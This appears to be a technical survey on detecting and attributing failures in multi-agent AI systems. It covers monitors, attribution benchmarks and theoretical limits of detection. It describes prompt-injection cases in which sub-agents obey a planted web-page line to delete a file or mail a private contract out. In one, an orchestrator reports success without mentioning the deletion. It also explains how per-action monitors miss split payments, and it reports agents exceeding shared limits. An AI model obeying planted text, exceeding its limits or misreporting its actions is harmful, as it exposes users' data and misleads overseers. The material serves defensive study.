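# Detecting and attributing failures that originate in sub-agents of multi-agent AI systems

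## Orchestrators, sub-agents and the four questions asked after a failure

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with software tools such as a web browser or mail client, and reads the result. A multi-agent system links several agents so that what one does depends on what another has passed to it. In one common arrangement, an orchestrator splits a task, delegates the parts to sub-agents and uses their results. When such a system fails, the harm can appear in a different part of the system from the mistake or attack that caused it. The system's operators have to notice the failure, find where it began and establish on whose authority the agents acted. Two kinds of method could help them. Runtime monitoring checks what agents do while they work, and static risk scoring uses an agent's configuration to estimate beforehand what it could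 do.

Such systems are still new in ordinary business. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study written for the Australian government, reports from talks with companies that few of them deliberately connect agents with each other. Coding tools are the exception, as they already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

### What goes down to a sub-agent and what comes back

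Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an AI developer's account of its own product, describes the pattern. A lead agent analyses the user's question, makes a plan and starts several sub-agents, which search at the same time. Each sub-agent has its own context window, the text that a model can take into account at once. The lead agent then compiles an answer from their findings. With Anthropic's models of the time, this design beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. However, multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a chat.

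An orchestrator delegates mostly by writing. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a research system, it fills in four fields: the task instruction, some context from earlier attempts, the model to use and the tools to allow. Only the instruction and the model are compulsory. According to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's manual for developers, the sub-agent receives its own standing instructions, the orchestrator's prompt, the project's general notes and the definitions of its tools. It does not receive the orchestrator's conversation, earlier tool results or standing instructions. The exception is a "fork", which starts with a copy of the whole conversation. The delegation rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, accordingly require every prompt to a sub-agent to be self-contained.

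A sub-agent usually cannot check its brief against the user's words, because it has never seen them. A poor brief from the orchestrator is enough to cause a failure that appears in the sub-agents' work. Anthropic found that each sub-agent needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. When the lead agent wrote only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent explored the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

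In *LCM* (2026), a system for managing long contexts, the orchestrator receives only a sub-agent's final answer and sees none of its intermediate tool calls. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal assistant built from such agents, counts this as a benefit because the orchestrator's context does not fill up with every page and file that its sub-agents open, so it can handle larger tasks. Designers have good reason to keep this arrangement and probably will, but it means the orchestrator has no direct knowledge of how its sub-agents got their results. The user may see even less, since the orchestrator may shorten the sub-agent's summary again before passing it on.

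*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a study of how orchestrators place their trust, describes a run in which a user asked for Python best practices from a local page. Someone had planted an instruction in the page to delete a file. One sub-agent fetched the page, deleted the file and returned the content the user wanted. A second sub-agent, assigned to verify, fetched the page again, confirmed the title, the headings and the nine topics, and carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator accepted both answers and gave the user a confident summary of the page that didn't mention the missing file. In this single run, the verification covered the content of the answer but not what the agents had done to get it.

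A trace, the ordered record of a run's messages, tool calls and results, can hold everything that the orchestrator never received. When users complained that agents missed obvious information, Anthropic's engineers could not tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor sources or broken tools until they added full tracing.

### A reader, a mail sub-agent and a planted line

The following case is invented, but its parts resemble those in published tests. An employee asks the firm's orchestrator to collect a supplier's new prices from the web and mail them to the purchasing team. The orchestrator has a reader sub-agent, which can open web pages, and a mail sub-agent, which can open the firm's files and send messages.

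1. The orchestrator asks the reader to open the supplier's page and report the prices.
2. The reader opens the page. An attacker has hidden a line in it: buyers must send their current contract to a certain address before the new prices apply.
3. The reader reports the prices, and lists the contract requirement among the supplier's terms.
4. The orchestrator tells the mail sub-agent to send the prices to the purchasing team and the contract to the address.
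5. The mail sub-agent sends both messages. A private file has now left the firm.
6. The orchestrator informs the employee that the purchasing team has the prices.

Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker has no access to the model or the user's request and, as *AttriGuard* (2026) explains with the example of an email assistant, works only through material that the agent will read. This works because the user's instruction and the page's text reach the model in one stream, and according to *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), the model has no reliable way to treat the instruction as a command and the page's text as data. By step 3, the planted line is a sentence in a sub-agent's report. Filters on a system's outer inputs never inspect such internal messages, a gap that *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) points out. All three agents are now compromised, meaning an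 attacker controls or has changed their behaviour. The reader was the entry point, and the orchestrator and the mail sub-agent are called infected agents because another agent's output manipulated them.

Detection means deciding whether something is wrong, and here something plainly is. But the employee reads only step 6, and the mail sub-agent did what its brief asked. To catch the failure, someone or something has to compare step 4 or 5 with the employee's original request, which never mentioned a contract.

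With decent logs, "Which agent acted?" is the easiest of the four questions to answer. Here, the mail sub-agent acted, at step 5. That answer is not much use on its own, because the next planted page will work just as well if the firm replaces the mail sub-agent.

The fault entered from the web page, through the reader, at step 2. Finding the entry point means working backwards from the harmful act. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) does this for a single agent that read a planted email and then sent a private address to an outsider. The method scores each earlier event by how much it influenced the agent's action. It identified the tool result containing the email as decisive, and within the email the injected sentence scored far above the text around it.

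Who answers for the failure? An agent acts on the authority of a principal, which may be a person, organisation or service. The delegation chain runs from the principal through any orchestrators to the agent that acted. Here it runs from the employee, on behalf of the firm, through the orchestrator to the mail sub-agent, so the firm answers. The attacker is to blame but is not part of that chain. No trace can determine whether the employee, the team that set up the orchestrator or a software vendor should bear the cost inside or outside the firm. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability to roles such as system owner in advance, so that it does not depend on finding one decisive actor afterwards.

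The mail sub-agent acted, the web page introduced the fault, and the firm answers for the result. People use the word "attribution" for all of these, which causes confusion. Reid and colleagues separate causal attribution (which agent or step caused the outcome) from principal attribution (who authorised the agent). Causal attribution fails when the record has gaps, when the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify, or when there is no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Principal attribution fails for more mundane reasons, such as several people sharing one service account. The example suggests splitting causal attribution further, because the agent that acted and the agent that let the fault in are different agents with different permissions. The reader agent could not send mail, but it got a message sent through an agent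 that could, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem.

### Attacks and honest mistakes

A planted instruction is only one way a fault can enter. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a runtime defence against prompt injection, memory poisoning and tool attacks. In memory poisoning, the attacker gets false or hostile text into a store that agents consult later. If the contract line had come from a note that the reader saved a month ago, the entry point would lie outside the trace of the failed run. In a tool attack, the hostile text comes from the agent's own tools. Agents often get their tools from an MCP server, a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, and further abilities from skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code. Strangers may have written either. The remaining source of faults is ordinary error, with no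 attacker involved.

*PropGuard* also gives a way to compute where the fault entered. It represents the run as a graph, with one node for each agent in each round and an arrow wherever a message, or the agent's own earlier state, feeds a later node. A model marks the harmful nodes and labels each with a risk source: message, tool, memory or the agent itself. The origin is any harmful node that no other harmful node points to. In the example, that is the reader, whose risk source is "tool", while the orchestrator and the mail sub-agent are labelled "message". The result depends entirely on the marking, so if the model doesn't mark the reader as harmful because its report looks harmless, the method names the orchestrator as the origin instead.

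The same failure can occur without an attack if the supplier's page only offers an address where customers may send contracts for review, and the reader misreports the offer as a requirement. Steps 3 to 6 can then be word for word the same as in the attack. Only the page text at step 2 distinguishes the two cases, and the orchestrator never receives it. An attack can also look like carelessness. In one test task in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), an agent summarises a document and reports a reversed decision without revealing that a hidden instruction caused the reversal, so the error looks like a misreading to a reviewer.

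Honest errors can also spread the way attacks do. Reid and colleagues retell a 2025 case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked for the list, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, spending more than eight hours each, while humans kept telling them that it did not exist. Anyone who read that trace expecting sabotage would see what looked like a planted file and several agents defending it.

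The difference between error and attack hardly matters for detection, since the sub-agent is no longer following its contract in either case. It matters a great deal for the response, because a misreading calls for a better brief, whereas an attacker will probably try again and may already have reached other runs. Research has covered these sources unevenly. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers and found that 66% dealt with an agent's inputs, mainly prompt injection, and 4.7% with misuse of its tools and other faults in its actions.

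### Before the run and during it

A static risk score is a number that a program computes before a run from an agent's declared tools, permissions, data access and autonomy, which are set in configuration files. In Anthropic's kit, a developer can set each sub-agent's allowed and forbidden tools, MCP servers, skills, memory, permission mode and maximum number of turns. A sub-agent without a tool list inherits every tool that is open to sub-agents, so a scorer that treats a blank field as "no tools" underestimates the sub-agent's risk. In the example, the firm could score both sub-agents on the day it installs them. The mail sub-agent would presumably score high, because it can open private files and write to outsiders, and the reader low. The firm could use these scores to see where damage can occur, but not to predict that the trouble will come in through the reader, and it could not use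 any static score to determine whether Tuesday's run went wrong.

A runtime monitor is a program or model that judges agents' messages and actions while the agents run. Its input is the part of the trace it can see, called the monitor's view. A monitor that shares the orchestrator's view sees the reader's report at step 3 and the order at step 4, but not the page behind them. One that watches only tool calls sees the page and the outgoing mail, but may not see the employee's request. Anthropic's software contains a small runtime monitor that scans a sub-agent's final message before the orchestrator reads it. It looks for imitations of the system's control tags, mentions of permission settings, and lines made to look like a new turn in the conversation. The reader's report would pass because its sentence about a contract matches none of these patterns.

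Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) point out in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that the trace viewers human overseers use collapse a chain of tool calls into a summary line such as "Analyze data", and that when a chain crosses from one agent to another, no single expanded view shows all of it.

### Measures

Suppose a monitor watches 200 runs, 20 of which contain a failure. It raises an alarm in 15 of those 20, a detection rate of 75%, and in 9 of the 180 clean runs, a false-positive rate of 5%. The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on the base rate of failures. A false-positive rate per message can't be compared directly with one per run. A monitor with a rate of 1% per message looks better than this one, but if its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 39% of clean runs of 50 messages.

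Two further measures concern attribution, and both are calculated only on runs known to have failed. Agent-level accuracy is the share of those runs in which a method identifies the agent given in the benchmark's label. Step-level accuracy is the share in which it identifies the decisive step, the one labelled as having settled the failure. A method that gets the agent right in 12 of the 20 failures and the step right in 5 scores 60% and 25%. It would do worse in live use, because somebody has to notice the failure first. With the monitor above, it would identify the right agent in 45% of failures, assuming that detection and correct attribution are independent.

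The labels themselves depend on the annotator's judgment. An annotator might mark step 3 of the example as decisive, where the reader passed on the planted line, or step 4, where the orchestrator could still have refused. A method that answers "the mail sub-agent, step 5" correctly names the agent that acted but scores zero against either label.

Delay is the time from the first harmful action to detection, measured in steps, turns or seconds. In the example, the first harmful action is at step 5. An alarm at step 6 is one step late and the contract is already gone, whereas an alarm at step 4 can prevent the harm. Some studies instead count from the arrival of the hostile text, which is step 2 in the example, so the alarm at step 4 would be two steps late. *AgentSentry* (2026) presents a defence that tests after each tool result whether the hostile text is driving the agent's next action.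 It reports that in a minority of cases the alarm came one or two turns after the text arrived, and only rarely as late as the final response.

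## What can be proved about detecting and attributing a failure

In the supplier example, a planted line and an honest misreading could lead to identical steps 3 to 6. A monitor that sees only what the orchestrator sees gets the same text in both cases, so it must give the same answer, however good its model is. This is a simple case of a limit that applies to every monitor, and the proof is short.

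### Two runs with the same view

A monitor is a rule that takes a view and returns either an alarm or silence. If a harmful run and a harmless run produce the same view, the monitor raises an alarm in both or in neither. Adding randomness to the rule doesn't help distinguish the runs, because the probability of an alarm is still the same in both.

Views in practice are rarely identical, but some are more common in harmful runs than in harmless ones. Let P(v) be the share of harmful runs that produce the view v, Q(v) the share of harmless runs that do, and a(v) the probability that the monitor raises an alarm when it sees v. The detection rate is the sum of a(v)P(v) over all views and the false-positive rate is the sum of a(v)Q(v), so:

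detection rate − false-positive rate = Σ a(v) × [P(v) − Q(v)]

A monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of views in harmful and harmless runs. This distance is 0 when harmful and harmless runs produce the same mix of views and 1 when they have no view in common. A monitor reaches the limit if it always raises an alarm on views that are more common in harmful runs and never on the others.

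Suppose a monitor sees only whether a payment request is labelled "urgent", as 30% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones are. If it raises an alarm on every urgent request, it detects 30% of harmful requests and falsely flags 20% of harmless ones. No rule based only on this label can make the detection rate exceed the false positive rate by more than 10 percentage points. To detect 95% of harmful requests, the monitor would also have to flag most non-urgent requests, which would raise its false positive rate to about 94%.

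*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) proves this bound for monitors that judge one message or step at a time, no matter how capable the underlying model is. In the paper's experiments, giving monitors a wider view restored detection only when that view showed the combined result in a form that made the harm visible.

The bound still holds when a monitor checks more messages with the same narrow view. False alarms add up over a long run. If harmful messages look like harmless ones and the monitor's errors are independent, alarms add up at the same rate in harmful runs.

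*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves a related result about agents that have to act. An agent can always choose a valid action exactly when, for every view it might have, all the situations that could produce that view share at least one valid action. If k situations look alike and have no valid action in common, the best guess is guaranteed to be right only one time in k. Extra agents don't help if they only talk among themselves, because everything they tell each other is computed from the views they started with. This is a problem for designs that rely on a reviewer or a vote among several models to catch failures, unless the reviewer can look at something the others could not.

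Heng tested this on 40 tasks in which three teams commit, revert and re-apply changes to a shared setting. A model solved all 40 when it could see the last event, but only between 12 and 17 when Heng hid that event. Chance would give about 13. Longer reasoning, reviewer roles and majority votes made no significant difference, but adding one sentence that stated the missing fact brought the score back to 40. Heng built the tasks to meet the theorem's condition, so they don't show how often ordinary runs meet it.

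### Two payments of 900

An orchestrator is using a venue sub-agent and a catering sub-agent to arrange an event. Each sub-agent can make payments of up to 1,000 without a manager's approval. The firm chose that limit so that nobody could send a supplier more than 1,000 without a manager seeing it. The venue sub-agent pays a hotel 900, then the catering sub-agent pays it another 900, so the hotel has received 1,800 that no manager approved. The payments may be for two legitimate invoices, or someone may have split one invoice to stay under the limit.

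A monitor that checks each payment separately can catch the breach only by raising an alarm at every payment of 900. In one harmless run, only the venue sub-agent pays the hotel 900, and in another, only the catering sub-agent does. If the monitor correctly raises no alarm in either run, it also raises none when both payments occur in one run, because it checks the same two payments one at a time. A monitor that stores the total paid to each recipient can detect the breach, because the hotel's total is 900 after the first payment and 1,800 after the second, and no harmless run produces a total of 1,800.

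The total has to cover the right payments, though. Separate totals for each sub-agent would each show only 900, and a daily total would miss payments made on either side of midnight. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing authority from agent to agent, sets a spending limit for each credential but leaves tracking cumulative spending to the software that runs the agents. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol, also deducts every sub-agent's spending from its parent's budget, so a group of sub-agents can never spend more than their parent is allowed to. That would stop the second payment if the orchestrator's own budget were 1,000. If it were 5,000, both payments would go through, because the protocol doesn't limit how much one recipient gets.

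Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, found the same gap in a live agent. The agent had a calendar task with a limit on total disclosure, and each disclosure was permitted on its own. Running on Qwen3-30B, it exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose reduced this only to 20 of 60. A guard that tracked cumulative disclosure reduced it to zero and blocked nothing in 120 harmless control runs. An agent running on Gemma-4 had the same gap in its monitoring but never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

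Agents that share a limit may exceed it even when they can see the running total. In one of Heng's tests, a team of three agents was limited to 20 commands in total. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs when the agents could not see the live count, and in four of five when they could. No run exceeded it when the harness, the software that carries out the agents' tool calls, refused the 21st command. Five runs per condition is very few, and the last result follows from how the harness works, but the test suggests that a component that can refuse an action should keep the total.

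Some failures are not apparent from a single run, even to a monitor that sees all of it. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal which slots are free but may not let the reasons for busy slots influence what it offers. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, it is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is acceptable on its own. Only a comparison of the two runs shows the breach, which is that the offer changed when nothing but the confidential reason did. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm detects none of these breaches.

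They then showed the case to nine language models acting as monitors. When the monitors judged one action at a time, eight never blocked the breach, and the ninth blocked it about as rarely as it blocked harmless actions. When they saw both runs together, eight flagged the breach every time and one flagged it in 17 of 30 trials. Seeing both runs made detection possible but did not guarantee it. A firm could also avoid the problem by giving the assistant only the free and busy times, so that it has nothing to leak.

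### How many alarms are real

Even a monitor with a good view can produce alarms that are mostly false if failures are rare. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is compromised, and a monitor detects 95% of compromised runs with a false-positive rate of 2%. Out of 100,000 runs:

- 100 are compromised, and the monitor raises an alarm in 95 of them.
- 99,900 are clean, and the monitor raises an alarm in 1,998 of them.

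That makes 2,093 alarms, of which 95 (about 4.5%) are real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the firm spends about 350 hours finding 95 compromised runs. Still, a run that triggers an alarm is about 45 times as likely to be compromised as a run picked at random.

Detecting every compromised run would raise the share of alarms that are real only to about 4.8%. Lowering the false-positive rate would help far more, but it would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1% before half the alarms were real. In a test where half the runs are compromised, about 98% of the same monitor's alarms would be real, so readers of a published precision figure (the share of alarms that are real) need to know what share of the test runs were compromised.

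A second monitor could check each alarm. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, about 90 real alarms and 40 false ones remain, so 69% are real. But independence is a strong assumption for two monitors that read the same view. The pair is also still a decision rule based on that view, so the total variation distance limits it as well.

A static risk score could also help by raising the base rate among the monitored runs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a score picks out 10,000 runs, a tenth of the total, and that these contain 80 of the 100 compromised ones. A firm that monitors only those runs gets 76 real alarms and about 198 false ones, so 28% of its alarms are real. It also misses 24 compromised runs, instead of the 5 it would miss if it monitored every run. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether static scores concentrate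 compromised runs this much, which is an empirical question.

### Which step decided the failure

Attributing a known failure requires a definition of the error responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a mistaken action in a failed run as decisive if replacing it with a correct one, while leaving the earlier steps unchanged, makes the run succeed. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the decisive error.

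The attribution then depends on what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness", which, read literally, also repairs any later mistakes. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead lets the run continue from the corrected step, so a later, unrelated mistake could still happen.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the decisive step as the earliest one after which every feasible continuation of the run fails. An error that a later agent is supposed to catch does not count as decisive, because the run can still recover.

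Three small cases show how far apart these definitions are:

- **Two wrong figures.** An orchestrator wants a company's revenue per employee. The revenue sub-agent reports a wrong revenue, then the headcount sub-agent independently reports a wrong headcount. The orchestrator divides one by the other, and nobody has the job of checking either figure.
- **A missed check.** A researcher sub-agent invents a fact. A checker sub-agent, whose job is to verify facts, approves it, and the orchestrator passes it on.
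- **The split payment.** The venue sub-agent pays first and the catering sub-agent second. Neither broke the limit per payment, so "correcting" a step here means withholding that payment.

| Case | Correct one step, let the rest unfold | Correct one step and all later mistakes | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wrong figures | No step qualifies | Revenue sub-agent | Revenue sub-agent |
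| A missed check | Researcher | Researcher | Checker |
| The split payment | Venue sub-agent | Venue sub-agent | Catering sub-agent |

When the revenue and headcount figures are both wrong, correcting either one leaves the other wrong, so no single correction makes the run succeed. If the definition calls for correcting later mistakes too, the revenue sub-agent is labeled the culprit only because it reported first. Had the headcount sub-agent reported first, the label would have changed even though neither agent did anything different. The point of no return has the same weakness, because the run can no longer succeed after the first wrong figure is reported.

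When no single correction is enough to fix a failure, the attribution method *DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the one whose correction reduces the failure most. This works when failure comes in degrees. For example, if the revenue is wrong by 40% and the headcount by 2%, the revenue sub-agent's error is the decisive one. If the task is simply marked right or wrong, neither correction alone reduces the failure, so the rule gives a tie.

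The missed check matters more for security. Chen and colleagues discuss a very similar case and attribute the failure to the verifier. This answer suits a developer who wants to know which safeguard didn't work. It is a poor answer if the researcher sub-agent is compromised, because the firm would repair the checker and leave the compromised agent running. The attribution also depends on the rest of the system. If the firm removes the checker, the decisive step moves back to the researcher, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

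"Every feasible continuation" is also hard to apply literally to language models. There is always some chance that a model will notice an error by luck, so failure would hardly ever be inevitable before the last irreversible action. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in practice by asking whether a later agent was explicitly responsible for checking.

The correction definitions are hard to apply because they require working out what would have happened with the correction. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) treats the corrected run as an idealisation and uses a model to estimate its outcome from the log, without running anything. Rerunning the system gives better evidence, but one successful rerun proves little, because model output is partly random and a failed run may succeed the second time without any correction. A careful test would compare success rates over many reruns with and without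 the correction.

The indistinguishability limit applies here too. If two runs leave the same record but have different culprits, no method can name the right one in both. For example, when the record omits an agent's brief, the agent can write the same sentence whether it misread a good brief or faithfully followed a bad one. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failures from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, whose logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. They judged that a developer could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures from such logs.

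### Failures without a single culprit

The split payment required both the venue sub-agent's payment and the catering sub-agent's payment. A definition can attribute the failure to the earlier or the later one, but that is a convention and doesn't help the firm decide which agent to fix. Either agent could repeat its payment alone and do no harm. The firm learns more from knowing that nothing in the system kept a total, but that omission isn't a step in the trace. Someone set the limit per payment before the run began, and finding who is responsible for that decision means looking at the delegation chain.

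When several steps qualify, *DeFA* (2026), another attribution method, has a model compare how directly each one explains the failure and how good the evidence is. It always gives a single answer, even when that is misleading.

Human experts often disagree as well. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three specialists reviewed 289 runs and marked every step they thought had led to failure. Of the steps that received any mark, 16.2% were marked by all three specialists and 56.1% by only one. The paper concludes that failures often have several valid attributions, depending on what an expert thinks the agents should have done. For example, one analyst might expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

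This probably overstates how much of the disagreement is inherent. In and colleagues let the specialists mark as many steps as they liked and deliberately gave them no guidance on which view to take. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators a fixed definition and got much better agreement, 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A clear definition seems to remove much of the disagreement. But as the three cases show, annotators can agree because they share a convention, and that convention may still lead them to name a different agent from the one a security team needs to find.

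### Whether an agent will ever cause harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) argues that no general procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will harm people. For any computation T, one can build a program that first runs T in isolation, where it can do no damage, and then runs a routine that certainly harms people. This program harms people if and only if T finishes, so a procedure that could always predict the harm could also predict whether any computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. The result is sometimes taken to mean that monitoring is hopeless, but it rules out only a procedure that works for every program and every input.

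Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem to reach a similar conclusion in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. According to the theorem, if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property.

These results rule out a procedure that is right about every possible program. They don't determine how often a given procedure is wrong on the runs a firm actually has. A monitor with 95% detection and 2% false positives already makes mistakes, so the theorem doesn't exclude it, nor does it prevent those figures from improving to 99% and 0.1%. The total variation distance does limit them, and it depends on the runs and on what the monitor can see.

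Checking whether something has gone wrong so far, as a runtime monitor does, is also easier than predicting whether an agent will ever cause harm, which covers an unlimited future. In the split payment, the second transfer is enough to establish the breach, whatever happens next. Pandey and colleagues show that a finite initial part of a run is always enough to prove a breach of this kind, so a monitor of single runs can catch it if it observes enough. Developers can also cap the number of steps. They can easily find out whether a program finishes within 50 steps by running it for 50 steps.

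Static scoring falls outside the theorem for another reason. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that Rice's theorem covers what a program does and not how it is built. A scorer can read from a configuration file whether a sub-agent has a mail tool, but it cannot decide for every possible agent whether the agent will misuse that tool. The score is therefore an estimate of behaviour even when all its inputs are exact. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build safety into an AI system's architecture instead of trying to verify an arbitrary finished model. In the supplier example, the mail server could refuse to deliver the sub-agent's messages to anyone outside the firm, so that nobody has to predict what the model will write.

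## Tests of attribution on recorded failures

These proofs do not give the error rate of any attribution method on ordinary traces. Measuring it requires labelled collections of failed runs. Zhang and colleagues published the first benchmark of this kind, Who&When, in May 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, labelled by human experts. In 126 of the runs, called the algorithm-generated split, a program assembled a team of agents for the task. The other 58, called the hand-crafted split, come from a system that people designed, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of sub-agents. These runs are usually much longer.

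### Three ways to question a model about a trace

Zhang and colleagues tried three procedures, each with a language model as the judge. The simplest gives the model the whole trace and asks once which agent caused the failure and at which step.

In step-by-step judging, the model reads the trace up to step 1, then up to step 2, and so on, deciding each time whether an error has just occurred and stopping at the first yes. Stopping at step 40 takes 40 calls, in which the model reads 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 steps of text. A model that wrongly stops at 5% of sound steps would get through the first 39 steps and reach an error at step 40 in only about 14% of runs.

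In binary search, a model judges which half of the trace contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. For a run of 64 steps, this takes only six calls, and the model reads about 126 steps in total. However, one wrong answer early on excludes the step with the error for good.

The best agent-level accuracy was 53.5%, from reading the whole trace at once, and the best step-level accuracy was 14.2%, from judging step by step. Later papers quote other figures for the same benchmark. For example, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives step-level accuracies of 25.5% on the algorithm-generated split and 8.8% on the hand-crafted one. These are the best results on each split, whereas the 14.2% is an average over both splits and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task given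 to the judge.

*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and got different numbers again. The three procedures reached a step accuracy of at most 20.1% on the algorithm-generated split and 7.5% on the hand-crafted one, while picking a step at random scored 15.1% and 4.6%. Some papers also pool the splits, and the pooled score mostly reflects the short runs because they make up 68% of the benchmark. A step accuracy on Who&When means little unless the paper states which split it used and whether the judge had the correct answer.

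### Injected errors, fuller traces and several right answers

Human labels are slow to produce and open to dispute. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark, instead gets its labels by replaying a successful run exactly up to some step and then injecting an error. It contains 12,326 failed runs made this way from 26 existing benchmarks, including some with images and video. These labels are far less open to dispute than human ones because each run succeeded without the injected error.

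Models do much better on these runs. *DeFA* reports that GLM-5.2, when it reads the whole trace at once, names the exact step in 17.9% of Who&When runs and in 69.7% of a sample of 300 Pro runs. Part of the gap is probably due to the shorter length of the Pro runs. The middle group of runs by length had 6 to 8 steps in the Pro sample and 11 to 32 in Who&When. Some Pro runs also have more than one accepted answer. Injected errors may also be easier to see, because everything before them comes from a run that went well, whereas a natural failure may have several doubtful steps before the decisive one. A score of 70% on Pro is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do on natural failures.

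Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant to measure how much attribution accuracy falls when a log omits the agents' inputs. It contains 220 failed runs from three systems, one of which is a single agent with separate modules for planning and tool use. A small program between the agents and their language models recorded every request and response. Each trace comes with the agents' configuration and a copy of the system that researchers can rerun.

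The best method that used only the recorded trace was an agent that searches through the record and looks up fields as it needs them. Chen and colleagues gave it progressively less to search:

| What the method could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata (task, configuration, system design) | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

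Step accuracy rose from 17% to 30%, a gain of 13 percentage points, which the paper headlines as a 76% relative improvement. Inputs, which include an orchestrator's briefs to its sub-agents, matter more than metadata for finding the step responsible for a failure.

Being able to rerun the system helped less. One method chose candidate steps, restarted the run from each and checked how a change would have affected the outcome. It raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about two more runs correctly attributed in each of the three systems. All these figures come from tests in which the method had the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, step accuracy was 26.1% from the trace alone and 27.6% with reruns. These lower figures are closer to what a firm could expect, since it seldom has the correct answer to a task it gives its agents.

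In and colleagues dropped the single label. In their benchmark, MP-Bench, the three experts' marks produce a ranking, with the steps that all three marked at the top. A model analyses the same trace three times, and the number of times it names each step produces a second ranking. The score compares the two rankings:

nDCG@5 = DCG@5 ÷ the highest possible DCG@5, where DCG@5 = Σ (2^rᵢ − 1) ÷ log₂(i + 1) for i = 1 to 5

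Here rᵢ reflects how many experts marked the step that the model ranked i-th. A step that many experts marked adds more to the score, and adds the most if the model ranked it first. A perfect ranking scores 1.

On hand-crafted systems, whose runs averaged 33 steps, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. On automatically assembled teams, whose runs averaged 8 steps, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31. Combining it with two OpenAI models raised the scores to as much as 0.50 and 0.82, probably because different models disagreed more with each other than a single model did with itself. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look poor at attribution by accepting only one answer.

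That is partly right, but the test is also easier, because a model gets credit for any step that at least one expert marked. A score well above random also doesn't mean that the model's first suggestion is the one to fix. For security work, the ranking has a further drawback, because it puts steps that only one expert marked at the bottom, and the entry point of an attack may well look harmless to most readers.

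MP-Bench also indicates how much labour a good method could save. An expert needed about 31 minutes for a hand-crafted run and 14 minutes for an automatically assembled one.

### Following an error through the trace

The three original procedures ask a model to find a bad step in a sequence of text. *DeFA* first works out which steps used the results of which others. It goes through a trace as follows:

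1. A model shortens very long steps and works out the rules by which messages belong together, such as a delegation and the work done in reply. An ordinary program applies these rules to the whole trace and links the matching steps.
2. The program cuts long traces into segments. For each segment, a model reads the full text along with summaries of all the other segments, and adds a link wherever a later step uses something from an earlier one.
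3. The model lists the steps in each segment that may break a requirement of the task.
4. For each suspicious step, the model traces where its content came from and whether later steps adopted, amplified or corrected it. Steps that it discovers on the way join the list of suspects.
5. A last call compares the suspects. The model considers whether a correct action was possible at each point and whether it would have made the run succeed, and then names one step.

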